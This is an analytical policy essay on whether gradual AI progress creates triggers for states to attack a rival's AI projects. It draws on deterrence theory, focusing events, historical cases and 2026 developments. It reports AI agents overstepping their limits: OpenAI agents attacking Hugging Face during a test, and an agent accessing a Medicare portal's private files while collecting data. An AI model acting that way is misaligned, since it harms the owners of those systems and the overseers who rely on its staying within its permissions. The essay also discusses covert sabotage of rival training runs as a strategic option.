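Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a useful red line, namely recursion, which under most projections would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to intervene. If it proved too fast, inspections could support earlier lines. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Courts also enforce vague words such as "reasonable". But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone.

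Vagueness has a real advantage, which is that a rival can't safely go right up to the line. Suppose a rival can take ten steps, each worth 1 unit. The threatener may secretly have chosen one of them as its line, and the rival thinks each is equally likely. Crossing the line brings a penalty that costs the rival 12 units and ends its advance. How far it goes depends on how sure it is that there is a line:

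| Rival's confidence that a line exists | Steps it takes |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | none |
| 80 per cent | 1 |
| 60 per cent | 5 |
| 40 per cent | all 10 |

If the rival is certain that a line exists, a vague threat stops it from taking any steps, whereas a line announced at the sixth step would allow it five without punishment. But a vague threat spreads the risk of punishment across all the steps. If the rival is only 40 per cent confident that a line exists, it never faces more than about a 6 per cent chance that the next step is the forbidden one, so it takes them all. A line announced at the sixth step would still stop that rival after five, because it would expect to gain 3.4 units and lose 4.8 by crossing. A vague line therefore suits a threatener whom everyone already believes, but nobody has yet carried out a declared threat to attack a rival's AI.

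Another reason the power grid is a poor parallel is that a government gives up very little in peacetime by leaving a rival's grid alone, so it has no need to find out where the line is. Staying well away from a vague line on AI would mean giving up commercial and scientific progress every month, and companies would keep asking how much further they could go.

Vague legal standards work because courts can settle disputes about them. When a driver and a victim disagree about what was reasonable, both have to accept the court's ruling, and later drivers can learn from it. The United States and China have no such court. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals can clarify their lines through continuing talks and that, if talks fail, early acts of sabotage will show that a state has gone too far.

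Sabotage can teach a rival where the red line is only if the rival recognises it as sabotage, knows who did it and connects it with a particular step. These conditions conflict with the advantages claimed for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert attacks partly because training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which hides the attacker's work. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who was responsible. But an engineer who thinks a cooling system has failed won't conclude that her government has crossed a foreign power's red line. An attacker who met the conditions would lose most of the protection of secrecy and face the risk of retaliation that Wildeford and Delaney describe.

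Being vague about the penalty does less harm than being vague about the limit. In September 1962 Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba without saying exactly what he would do. The warning failed to prevent the deployment, but when American aircraft photographed the missiles, neither Kennedy nor his advisers had to debate whether they were what he had warned against. A government could similarly name a visible act, such as moving a leading AI project into a bunker, and leave its response open. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, and Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival's decision to harden its facilities despite warnings as confirmation of its intentions. A bunker takes years to build and is much easier to recognise than a level of intelligence. But the line would protect the threatening government's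 ability to attack, and a rival that left its data centres exposed could keep improving its AI without crossing the line.

A government can also make a vague threat because it hasn't decided where its limit is. If its leaders have privately agreed on a limit, ambiguity may keep the rival cautious while they know when to act. Otherwise, they will have the same argument over each new model, and the vagueness will give them a reason to wait for the next one.

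## Which AI events could become a trigger anyway?

A government that can't draw a red line on AI progress may still find an occasion to attack, because companies and governments take specific actions on specific dates. An event can serve as a trigger only if a rival government can detect and identify it, considers it dangerous, and still has time to respond usefully. The approaching start-up of Iraq's reactor in 1981 met all these conditions, but hardly any AI event does.

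### A company says it has built AGI

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The company's launch materials made no formal AGI claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

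AGI was once a trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) reports Brockman saying that it no longer was, and that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". If two companies that could take each other to court gave up on AGI as a trigger, rival governments will probably find it no easier to use.

Before Brockman made his claim, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had announced in March that AGI had arrived, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Huang said so again in September, without defining AGI, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). Marcus replied that Astra fell short of the usual definitions.

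Chinese technology news covered Astra as a product launch. Sina's *刚刚，GPT-6正式发布！OpenAI：欢迎来到AGI时代* (2026) repeated Brockman's welcome in its headline and remarked that OpenAI had unilaterally declared the start of the AGI era. AGI may also matter less in Beijing. Ámbito's *China se distanció de las alarmas de EEUU sobre la IA* contrasts the American picture of a race to AGI with a Chinese view that the technology's value lies mainly in its applications.

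### A developer says its model is dangerous

OpenAI had made a more precise announcement two days earlier. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out levels of dangerous capability in advance. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

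On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

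The evidence included Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can build attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. Working with experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

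OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities. The company had already delayed parts of Astra's development, partly because other OpenAI models had attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July.

The designation has strengths as a possible trigger. Outsiders usually learn what a model can do when a company releases it, but this time they had almost four weeks' warning. The date was clear, and the ability to break into well-protected computers bears directly on a rival's security. However, OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the results itself. Astra's apparent improvement also varied by test. According to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, Astra scored 100 per cent on one hacking test, up from its predecessor's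 5.5 per cent, but only 42 per cent on another, up from 30.

Company thresholds also tend to measure potential harm to society rather than changes in the balance of power. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed choosing them by the harm a model could do, such as a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion. The safeguards these thresholds trigger may reassure the public but not a rival government. Restricting Astra's hacking skills to vetted users keeps them from criminals, but China could reasonably assume that American agencies will have access.

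The announcement also came too late for an attack to stop Astra, because the model already existed and OpenAI could keep copies of it. An attack could at most have delayed later versions. OpenAI disclosed that it had restarted a large training run on 28 August, a date that might have helped an attacker.

### How Beijing responded

On 13 September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on the dangers of AI. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but didn't allege that anyone had used either against China. Both models were older than Astra, which Chen didn't mention. His article may have gone to press too early to include it, so the omission doesn't prove that Beijing ignored the designation.

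The legal scholar Henry Gao thinks Chen effectively drew a red line before talks with Washington, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). But Chen neither named a capability that the United States must not develop nor threatened a penalty. His remedies were mostly domestic, such as tighter party control and government supervision. His first worry was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumours.

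Still, AI's hacking ability seems to worry Beijing more than talk of AGI does. Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră*, relaying a Financial Times report, cites officials, diplomats and academics who say advances at Anthropic and OpenAI have made Beijing more concerned about its own cyber defences.

The United States reacted more strongly to Mythos than China did. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes the US response as a de facto licensing system for advanced models, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, calls the US government's review of Astra voluntary. A declaration of danger may therefore lead a government to restrain its own companies before any foreign government acts.

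### A laboratory says it has automated its research

Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully autonomous AI research as MAIM's red line, so a company's claim to have achieved it should be an obvious trigger. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter based, according to the policy institute IFP, on the claim that their employers are close to fully autonomous AI research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect it by 2028, while a simple METR forecast has AI automating over 99 per cent of research tasks by 2032.

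Claims of partial automation will probably come first, and each will look like the one before. IFP describes an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety. The company's models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who had about the same time. A rival could read that as the beginning of full automation or as one good result on one problem. Most of the acceleration could also happen before full automation.

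Beijing might also distrust the claim. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and warned that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against spreading "threat narratives" (Global Times, *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*). China Daily, a state newspaper, called the appeal "a coordinated play" to slow China's advance and keep American investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Chinese officials may privately take such warnings more seriously than state newspapers suggest.

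### A government takes over the laboratories

If the US government merged the leading American AI labs into a government project, it would be much harder to explain their progress as commercial. The merger would happen at an identifiable time, which might be years before any decisive capability. It could also concentrate people and computers in fewer places, making them easier to attack.

But rivals may already assume that the laboratories serve the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers saw AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. These writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power, so they would learn less from a formal takeover than the American public would. Washington would likewise learn less from a Chinese takeover, since China already requires public AI services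 to pass a security review and register before launch.

A government could also take control gradually, through contracts, reviews and security clearances. The American government has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military AI awards with a ceiling of $200 million, and none of the awards looked like nationalisation.

### Buildings, chips and stolen models

A rival can use satellites to watch a very large data centre being built, so it has plenty of time to act. But a data centre can open one hall at a time, and the opening doesn't show whether the computers inside will train a new model or answer customers' questions. No particular size stands out as a trigger either. OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and says more are coming.

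The theft of a model's weights would give a grievance to the leading country, not the one that is behind. The closest case so far involves distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the next day and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). Outright theft would be more serious, but the victim might not notice it for months, and bombing the thief's data centre wouldn't destroy every copy.

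A cut in chip supply would be much easier to notice, and it could turn a gradual disadvantage into a deadline for acting. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and the laggard has 40, and both double every year. The leader stays 2.5 times ahead. If the laggard then loses all its supply, its existing chips keep working, but the leader is 5 times ahead after one year and 10 times ahead after two. The laggard would know the day its relative position began to worsen, and that waiting would make it worse.

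American export controls have not had this effect so far. They cut off only part of China's chip supply, and China Daily argues that they have failed, citing the success of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K3. A blockade of Taiwan or a war there would cut off far more, and might deprive both countries of chips at once.

### A military demonstration

If a state showed that it could track its rival's missile submarines, the rival would have good reason to fear for its nuclear deterrent. But the rival would also know to change its patrols or move its submarines somewhere safer. A state with this ability would therefore usually gain more by hiding it, unless it wanted to frighten its rival into a concession.

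The same is true of hacking. OpenAI is reporting the two flaws that Astra discovered to the software's maintainers, who can then repair them, whereas an intelligence agency that wanted to use those flaws would have kept them secret.

Public accusations are less convincing than a demonstration. When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028, Beijing complained that this was speculation without evidence, according to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026).

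### How the events compare

| Event | Visible to the rival? | Hard to mistake? | Dangerous in the rival's eyes? | Early enough to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to have built AGI | Yes | No | Little sign of it so far | Unclear |
| Developer declares its own danger threshold crossed | Yes, if it publishes | Partly | Yes, for hacking | Only for later models |
| Claim of fully automated research | Only if announced | No | Yes, if believed | Perhaps too late |
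| Government takes over laboratories | Yes, if done openly | Mostly | Probably | Yes |
| Very large data centre opens | Yes | The building, but not its purpose | Weakly | Yes |
| Theft of model weights | Often not | No | Yes, to the victim | No |
| Chip cut-off or Taiwan crisis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military demonstration | Only if the owner chooses | Mostly | Yes | Probably too late |

Widely publicised AI events tend to reveal little about military power, because companies publicise whatever attracts customers. Governments have the most reason to hide the events that would reveal the most about it, such as the discovery of a way to find submarines. If a rival did learn of one, the timing of the trigger would depend on its spies or on a leak, much as a journalist's question hurried Israel's attack on Syria's reactor.

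Only a chip cut-off or a crisis over Taiwan passes every test. Each would be an act by one government against another rather than a step in AI progress, so the victim would be aggrieved as well as afraid.

### Does the claim have to be true?

Repeated exaggeration makes true claims less convincing. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that an American laboratory has a system that threatens China's survival, and that any laboratory with such a system would announce it. If one in a hundred laboratories without such a system would falsely announce one, an announcement raises Beijing's estimate to 67 per cent. If one in ten would, the estimate rises only to 17 per cent. Years of exaggerated claims may therefore make an attack less likely.

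A minister who already favours an attack could use an AI announcement to argue that something has changed since last month. He could quote Astra's score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, while an opponent could quote its score of 62.7 per cent. Both scores are genuine, according to Business Standard. Astra got the higher one when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and the lower one on the standard version, which removes that reasoning between moves. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, said the result wasn't proof of AGI, but a government looking for an occasion to attack could leave that out.

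Rivals have a slightly better chance of checking such claims than they had at the start of 2026. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that they would set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents and that he expected them to exchange methods of testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A worried government could use the channel to ask whether a frightening announcement was true, although it would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

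## Do governments need a shock before they take drastic action?

A government may confirm that a rival's new AI is dangerous and still be unable to attack openly, because a risk that alarms its analysts may not worry its legislature or voters. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that moves an issue up the political agenda, and they have found that a sudden disaster can draw attention that years of statistics did not. If states need such an event before they can attack openly, gradual AI progress could hold them back until something went badly wrong.

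### How events get attention

The term comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who thought governments take up a new policy when three things that usually develop separately come together. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises them as a problem competing for officials' attention, a proposal already worked out, and a favourable political mood. Statistics and reviews can reveal a problem, but Kingdon thought it often also needs a push, such as a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience.

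Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed the idea so that he could test it. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, that harms a particular place or group or shows that such harm is possible, and that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will get. The release of a slightly better AI model does not meet most of these criteria.

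Public attention often doesn't lead to new policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and produced the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings, which also dominate the news, seldom lead to new laws because each side promotes its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event tends not to be enough, and that governments more often act after the same failure has happened repeatedly. The opportunity for new policy usually lasts only while the public and the press are paying attention.

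Slow problems can attract as much attention as sudden disasters if they speed up. DeLeo and colleagues examined how often the New York Times and members of Congress mentioned several infectious diseases between 1995 and 2020. COVID-19 dominated the agenda much as a sudden disaster would, even though experts had expected something like it and it took weeks to spread. People seemed to pay less attention to each day's cases than to milestones such as 100,000 or a million. Bird flu built up slowly over several years, and American policymakers used the time to prepare, for instance by revisiting vaccine liability laws.

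If AI follows the same pattern, slow progress would mostly lead governments to prepare, while a rapid run of advances could alarm them as much as a single disaster. The alarm might then peak at a round number, the kind of point Schelling's players converged on. But the laws Congress passed during the first months of COVID-19 mostly dealt with the immediate damage and did little to prevent another pandemic.

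### Earthquakes and hurricanes

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Its model explains how much attention an event gets by media coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many people join the debate, and their attitudes to existing policy. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, the model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes because earthquakes involve more politics.

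Witnesses before Congress who discussed a specific earthquake or hurricane mostly talked about disaster relief. When they discussed no specific event, hurricane witnesses still talked about relief, but earthquake witnesses talked about the federal programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Earthquake scientists and engineers promoted this programme between disasters, so a new earthquake gave them an audience for it. Birkland found no comparable group for hurricanes.

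*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that interest groups often try to draw more attention to an issue or limit it after an event. An oil spill, for example, helps environmental groups and puts oil companies on the defensive.

People who wanted to attack a rival's AI would therefore do better if they had a plan and organised supporters before the shock came. MAIM outlines such a plan. But many more people have spent years drafting rules for AI companies, so an AI disaster would probably help the supporters of regulation first. Military staffs may have secret plans, but those would have no public following.

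### Shocks that carried an existing policy

By the summer of 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's officials had drafted a resolution for Congress to authorise force in Southeast Asia. On 2 August, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later the navy reported a second attack, which almost certainly never happened. Congress passed a resolution on 7 August, unanimously in the House and with two votes against in the Senate.

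Johnson ordered one round of air strikes but held back from sustained bombing. The Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, killed Americans at Bien Hoa air base just before the November election and at a Saigon hotel on Christmas Eve, but Johnson did not retaliate either time. In late January 1965 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, warned him that the current policy would end in defeat. On 7 February the Viet Cong killed eight Americans at Pleiku. Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and sustained bombing of the North began in March.

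Bundy later remarked that Pleikus were like streetcars, meaning that another would soon come along. The record largely supports him, since the attacks in November and December could have served the same purpose. By February, the biggest change was in the advice Johnson was getting. But Bundy was in South Vietnam at the time and visited the wounded, so Pleiku may also have affected him personally, which is one of the pushes Kingdon lists.

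Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, is a closer parallel to AI because it killed nobody and revealed a rival's technical progress. Supporters of federal education funding had been losing in Congress for years. After Sputnik they presented the funding as a matter of national security, and Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958. Congress also created NASA that year. President Eisenhower resisted many of the larger demands for military spending. The shock led the United States to compete harder with the Soviet Union, but not to attack it.

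The attacks of 11 September 2001 helped bring about the invasion of Iraq, which had no part in them. Congress had made the removal of Saddam Hussein official American policy in 1998, and within days of the attacks some officials proposed attacking Iraq. The United States invaded in March 2003, eighteen months later, which is a long time for such an opportunity to last. The administration kept attention on Iraq with new claims about its weapons, most of which turned out to be false. A state that wants to attack a rival's AI might similarly take advantage of a disaster that the rival didn't cause.

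These cases are easy to remember because the policy went ahead. Officials who waited for an occasion that never came or failed to use one that did have left less of a record, so these cases can't show how often a shock is enough.

### Does another one always come along?

Scholars disagree about whether Bundy's comparison fits the outbreak of war in 1914. William Thompson, in *A Streetcar Named Sarajevo* (2003), argued that rivalries among the great powers had become so entangled that some incident was likely to set off a war. Richard Ned Lebow doubted that any incident would have done. The assassination at Sarajevo outraged the Austrian and German emperors and killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, a leading opponent of war in Vienna. Another crisis might not have had these effects, and the conditions for war might have passed within a few years. Both men have chapters in *Causal explanations,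 necessary conditions, and case studies*, edited by Goertz and Levy (2005), in which Paul Schroeder goes further and discusses the war as unavoidable.

Part of the disagreement is about how many incidents would serve. Suppose that one AI incident a month makes headlines, and that each has the same independent chance of being usable by a government that wants to attack:

| Share of incidents that would serve | Chance of at least one within a year | Within five years |
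|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 93 per cent | Almost certain |
| 1 in 50 | 22 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 1 in 200 | 6 per cent | 26 per cent |

In the first row, Bundy is right and the government hardly has to wait. In the last, it could easily still be waiting when the rival's lead becomes too large to stop. The share also depends on the government, because leaders who badly want to act will accept a weaker excuse. For example, the United States used a reported second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin to justify military action in Vietnam, although that attack never happened.

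### Would the public support an attack without a shock?

Survey experiments suggest that a large part of the public may support a preventive strike before anything terrible has happened. *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013) surveyed people in the United States and Britain about a hypothetical country that was about to build its first nuclear weapon. Some respondents were told the country was a democracy and others that it was an autocracy, and they were asked whether their own government should attack its nuclear sites.

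About half of the Americans and a third of the British supported attacking the autocracy. Support was more than ten percentage points lower in both countries when the target was a democracy. The main differences were that respondents saw the democracy as less threatening and an attack on it as less moral. They didn't expect attacking it to be much costlier. In *Democratic Peace or Clash of Civilizations?*, Johns and Davies ran similar experiments in the two countries and also found somewhat more support for using force against dictatorships than against democracies.

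China isn't a democracy, so these results suggest that American voters might be fairly receptive to an attack on its AI. However, Tomz and Weeks described a weapon that everybody understands and a deadline only months away, and gradual AI progress provides neither. Unlike China, their imaginary country also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Approving of an air strike in a survey is easy, and support might fall quickly if the target fired back.

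Public support may in turn influence decision-makers. PRC Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British members of parliament and American and British government employees. Those who learned that the public backed the first use of nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear adversary were significantly more willing to endorse it themselves, and they also changed their views on whether their leaders would order it. A shock could therefore matter even to officials who had already made up their minds, because they might expect the public to forgive them.

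But leaders sometimes use force without waiting for a disaster or a public campaign. The United States attacked Iran in February 2026 without a shock like Pleiku, which suggests that a president can begin an air campaign without one if he expects the enemy to be weak. Starting an attack on China that way would be much harder.

### What happened after DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The investor Marc Andreessen called the model AI's Sputnik moment. The episode resembled a focusing event, since people who had paid little attention to Chinese AI learned of its progress all at once. But the harm fell mainly on shareholders, and most of Nvidia's value returned within months.

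Trump called DeepSeek's release a wake-up call for American industry. Italy blocked the DeepSeek app over data protection, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government systems. In April the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision that summer. Supporters of export controls cited DeepSeek as a reason to tighten them, while opponents cited it as evidence that they had failed. As with school shootings, both sides used the event to press for policies they already favoured. No government is known to have used it to justify an attack on Chinese AI.

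The idea of attacking persisted. When CNAS discussed strikes on Chinese data centres in August 2026, Global Times complained that the mainstream American press had largely ignored the report, and accused the press of feeding war fever by its silence. A simpler explanation for the lack of coverage is that few American readers were interested. Global Times also presented the report as a reason for closer international cooperation on AI.

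### When AI agents broke in

The incidents of 2026 came closer to Birkland's definition, because AI agents broke into systems that belonged to other people. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In September, the Australian government learned that another OpenAI agent had in June entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

OpenAI's agent had been collecting public health data. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent accessed three government websites and opened private files of general Medicare data. OpenAI didn't detect the breach until August, and reported it the next month to a public email inbox. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* reports that OpenAI says its agent saw no patient records. Information Age's *Inside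 OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries within the Australian government too.

The breach was mild for a focusing event. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it minor, and the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government still ordered a rapid review. On 10 November it published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Others led the government to promise a regulator that can test models and penalise companies, and to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent its AI from doing serious harm.

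The Australian government already wanted much of this. Parliament had set up its AI committee in August, before anyone in government had heard from OpenAI about the breach. The government also planned to introduce national standards for advanced AI by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. The breach added incident reporting and possible criminal penalties to a policy already under way, much as Sputnik helped the supporters of federal education spending.

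The most likely opponents also put up little resistance. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee in October and described new safeguards. He also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. The committee asked for more. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it wanted independent experts inside the leading companies, and early access for security agencies to new models trained in Australia. The government now plans to introduce its law in 2027, by which time public attention may have faded.

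Rules like these can also fail to trigger action when harm builds up gradually. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, used ten cases to test a system for reporting AI incidents and compared the system with existing laws. They found that California's SB 53 covers "a single incident" and has no way to add up small ones. Under that law, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. European financial regulators, by contrast, require firms to add together related computer failures with the same cause. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI regulators respond to abnormal changes in the rate or severity of harm, so that they can act without waiting for a disaster.

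### Regulation, talks or attack

So far these incidents have pushed governments mainly towards regulation at home. An American company's agents broke into Hugging Face and into the computers of an American ally, so neither victim had a hostile state to blame. The obvious remedy was to make the company behave better, and attacking Chinese data centres would not have prevented the next breach.

The incidents may also have encouraged talks. Washington and Beijing plan a channel for reporting serious incidents, as one would expect after a summer of break-ins. But the two governments had other reasons to talk, and the timing doesn't prove that the break-ins mattered.

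As of December 2026, there was no public sign that any government had used these incidents to prepare an attack on a rival's AI. That is only modest evidence that no government would do so after a worse incident. If a Chinese agent had shut down American hospitals, many people in Washington would have called it an attack, whether or not Beijing had intended it. Those who already wanted to strike Chinese data centres could then have cited patients' deaths, and the companies that now accept blame for their own agents would have had strong reason to blame China.

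This applies mainly to open force, since covert sabotage needs no public support. Johnson had approved secret raids on North Vietnam months before the Tonkin Gulf incident, and he needed Congress only for the larger war. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges before the public knew it existed, and no disaster had prepared voters for it. A public shock might even make sabotage harder, since the rival would expect it and check its computers.

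## Does long uncertainty push rivals toward war?

A government that wants to attack a rival but has no good occasion will wait, and waiting may change how much risk it will accept. The third view of gradual progress is that this mounting tension eventually starts a war. A weaker version of the argument is that rivals who sometimes misread each other will have more chances to do so in twenty years than in two, even if their willingness to take risks stays the same.

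### Speed as a cure

Sarah Kreps, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues for something close to the weaker version. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. A state that can't tell whether its rival's new weapon is for defence assumes the worst and arms itself in response, and each side may come to think that striking soon is safer than facing a stronger enemy later. She thinks AI makes the dilemma worse, partly because its progress is hard to observe and partly because private companies do most of the work, on timetables that governments don't set. A company's misstep could therefore start a crisis that no government wanted.

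A quick move to AGI would shorten the uncertain period, which she compares to the early Cold War, from 1945 to 1962. She also expects AGI itself to help governments avoid misreading each other, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a military manoeuvre or how a blockade would affect its domestic politics. Governments and companies would build their own simulators and voluntarily adopt common ways of testing them, so that rivals worked from similar forecasts.

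All this depends on rivals being able to see the progress, as Kreps assumes they can. She suggests that tracking chips and energy use could confirm some of what companies disclose. But she admits that a state that disclosed its progress alone might fall behind, and that China might prefer secrecy. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. Companies such as Anthropic also hold back finished models, which further weakens Kreps's assumption.

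Kreps also compares fast, visible progress with slow, hidden progress, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from speed. Slow progress that everyone could see would give governments information and time to use it.

### Speed as the danger

Miles Brundage, whose essay follows hers, agrees that crises are likely but attributes them to the pace of AI progress. One crisis he describes is a "flash war", named after the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as automated trading systems reacted to one another. Automated military systems might similarly escalate a minor incident before any leader understood what was happening. In another, a state attacks because it believes its rival is close to an AI that could disable the attacker's nuclear weapons. Brundage calls this a preemptive war, although it is preventive in the sense used here.

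He thinks the usual reasons to doubt such a war are weaker for AI. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and build contacts between their armed forces. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, so leaders might feel they had to act on incomplete information before it was too late.

Rapid change could also make promises less reliable. States keep many agreements partly because they expect to deal with each other again and know that a cheated partner can retaliate. If one state might soon be too powerful to punish, its rival has less reason to trust any agreement made today.

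Kreps and Brundage therefore draw opposite lessons from the same seventeen years. The superpowers had more time to blunder but also more time to learn. They set up a direct hotline only in 1963, after the Cuban crisis made the need for one clear. A faster nuclear race would have left fewer years for crises, but the two sides might have had thousands of missiles before they had the hotline.

They also disagree about how long the uncertain period will last. Kreps forecasts at least 15 years, while Brundage expects it to last only until the end of 2027. Brundage predicted that AI would be superhuman at almost all aspects of coding by the end of 2025. That was too early, judging by how often OpenAI's agents still failed at some coding tasks in October 2026. If his 2027 date is also too early, governments may face the long wait that worries Kreps.

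### How much extra danger can speed bring?

Suppose the slow path to AGI takes 20 years and carries a 1 per cent chance of a major war each year. The chance of war over the whole period is then 18 per cent. A faster path would carry the same total danger if its yearly risk were higher by these amounts:

| Length of the path | Yearly risk that gives an 18 per cent chance of war |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 per cent |
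| 10 years | 2 per cent |
| 5 years | 3.9 per cent |
| 2 years | 9.6 per cent |

Going four times as fast takes about a quarter of the time, so it is safer overall only if it raises the yearly risk less than about fourfold. Nobody can measure these risks, but Kreps and Brundage would each have to compare the total risk of the slow and fast paths. Kreps would need to show more than that a long wait brings more crises, and Brundage more than that a fast race makes each year more dangerous.

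In the bargaining model discussed earlier, a government attacks only if power shifts faster than its limit, so the yearly risk of war doesn't rise in proportion to the speed of the shift. With the earlier numbers, if the government discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, shortening a 30-point decline from 20 years to 5 adds no risk of war, but shortening it to 2 years leads to war. A government that discounted the future at only 2 per cent a year would attack even if the decline took 20 years.

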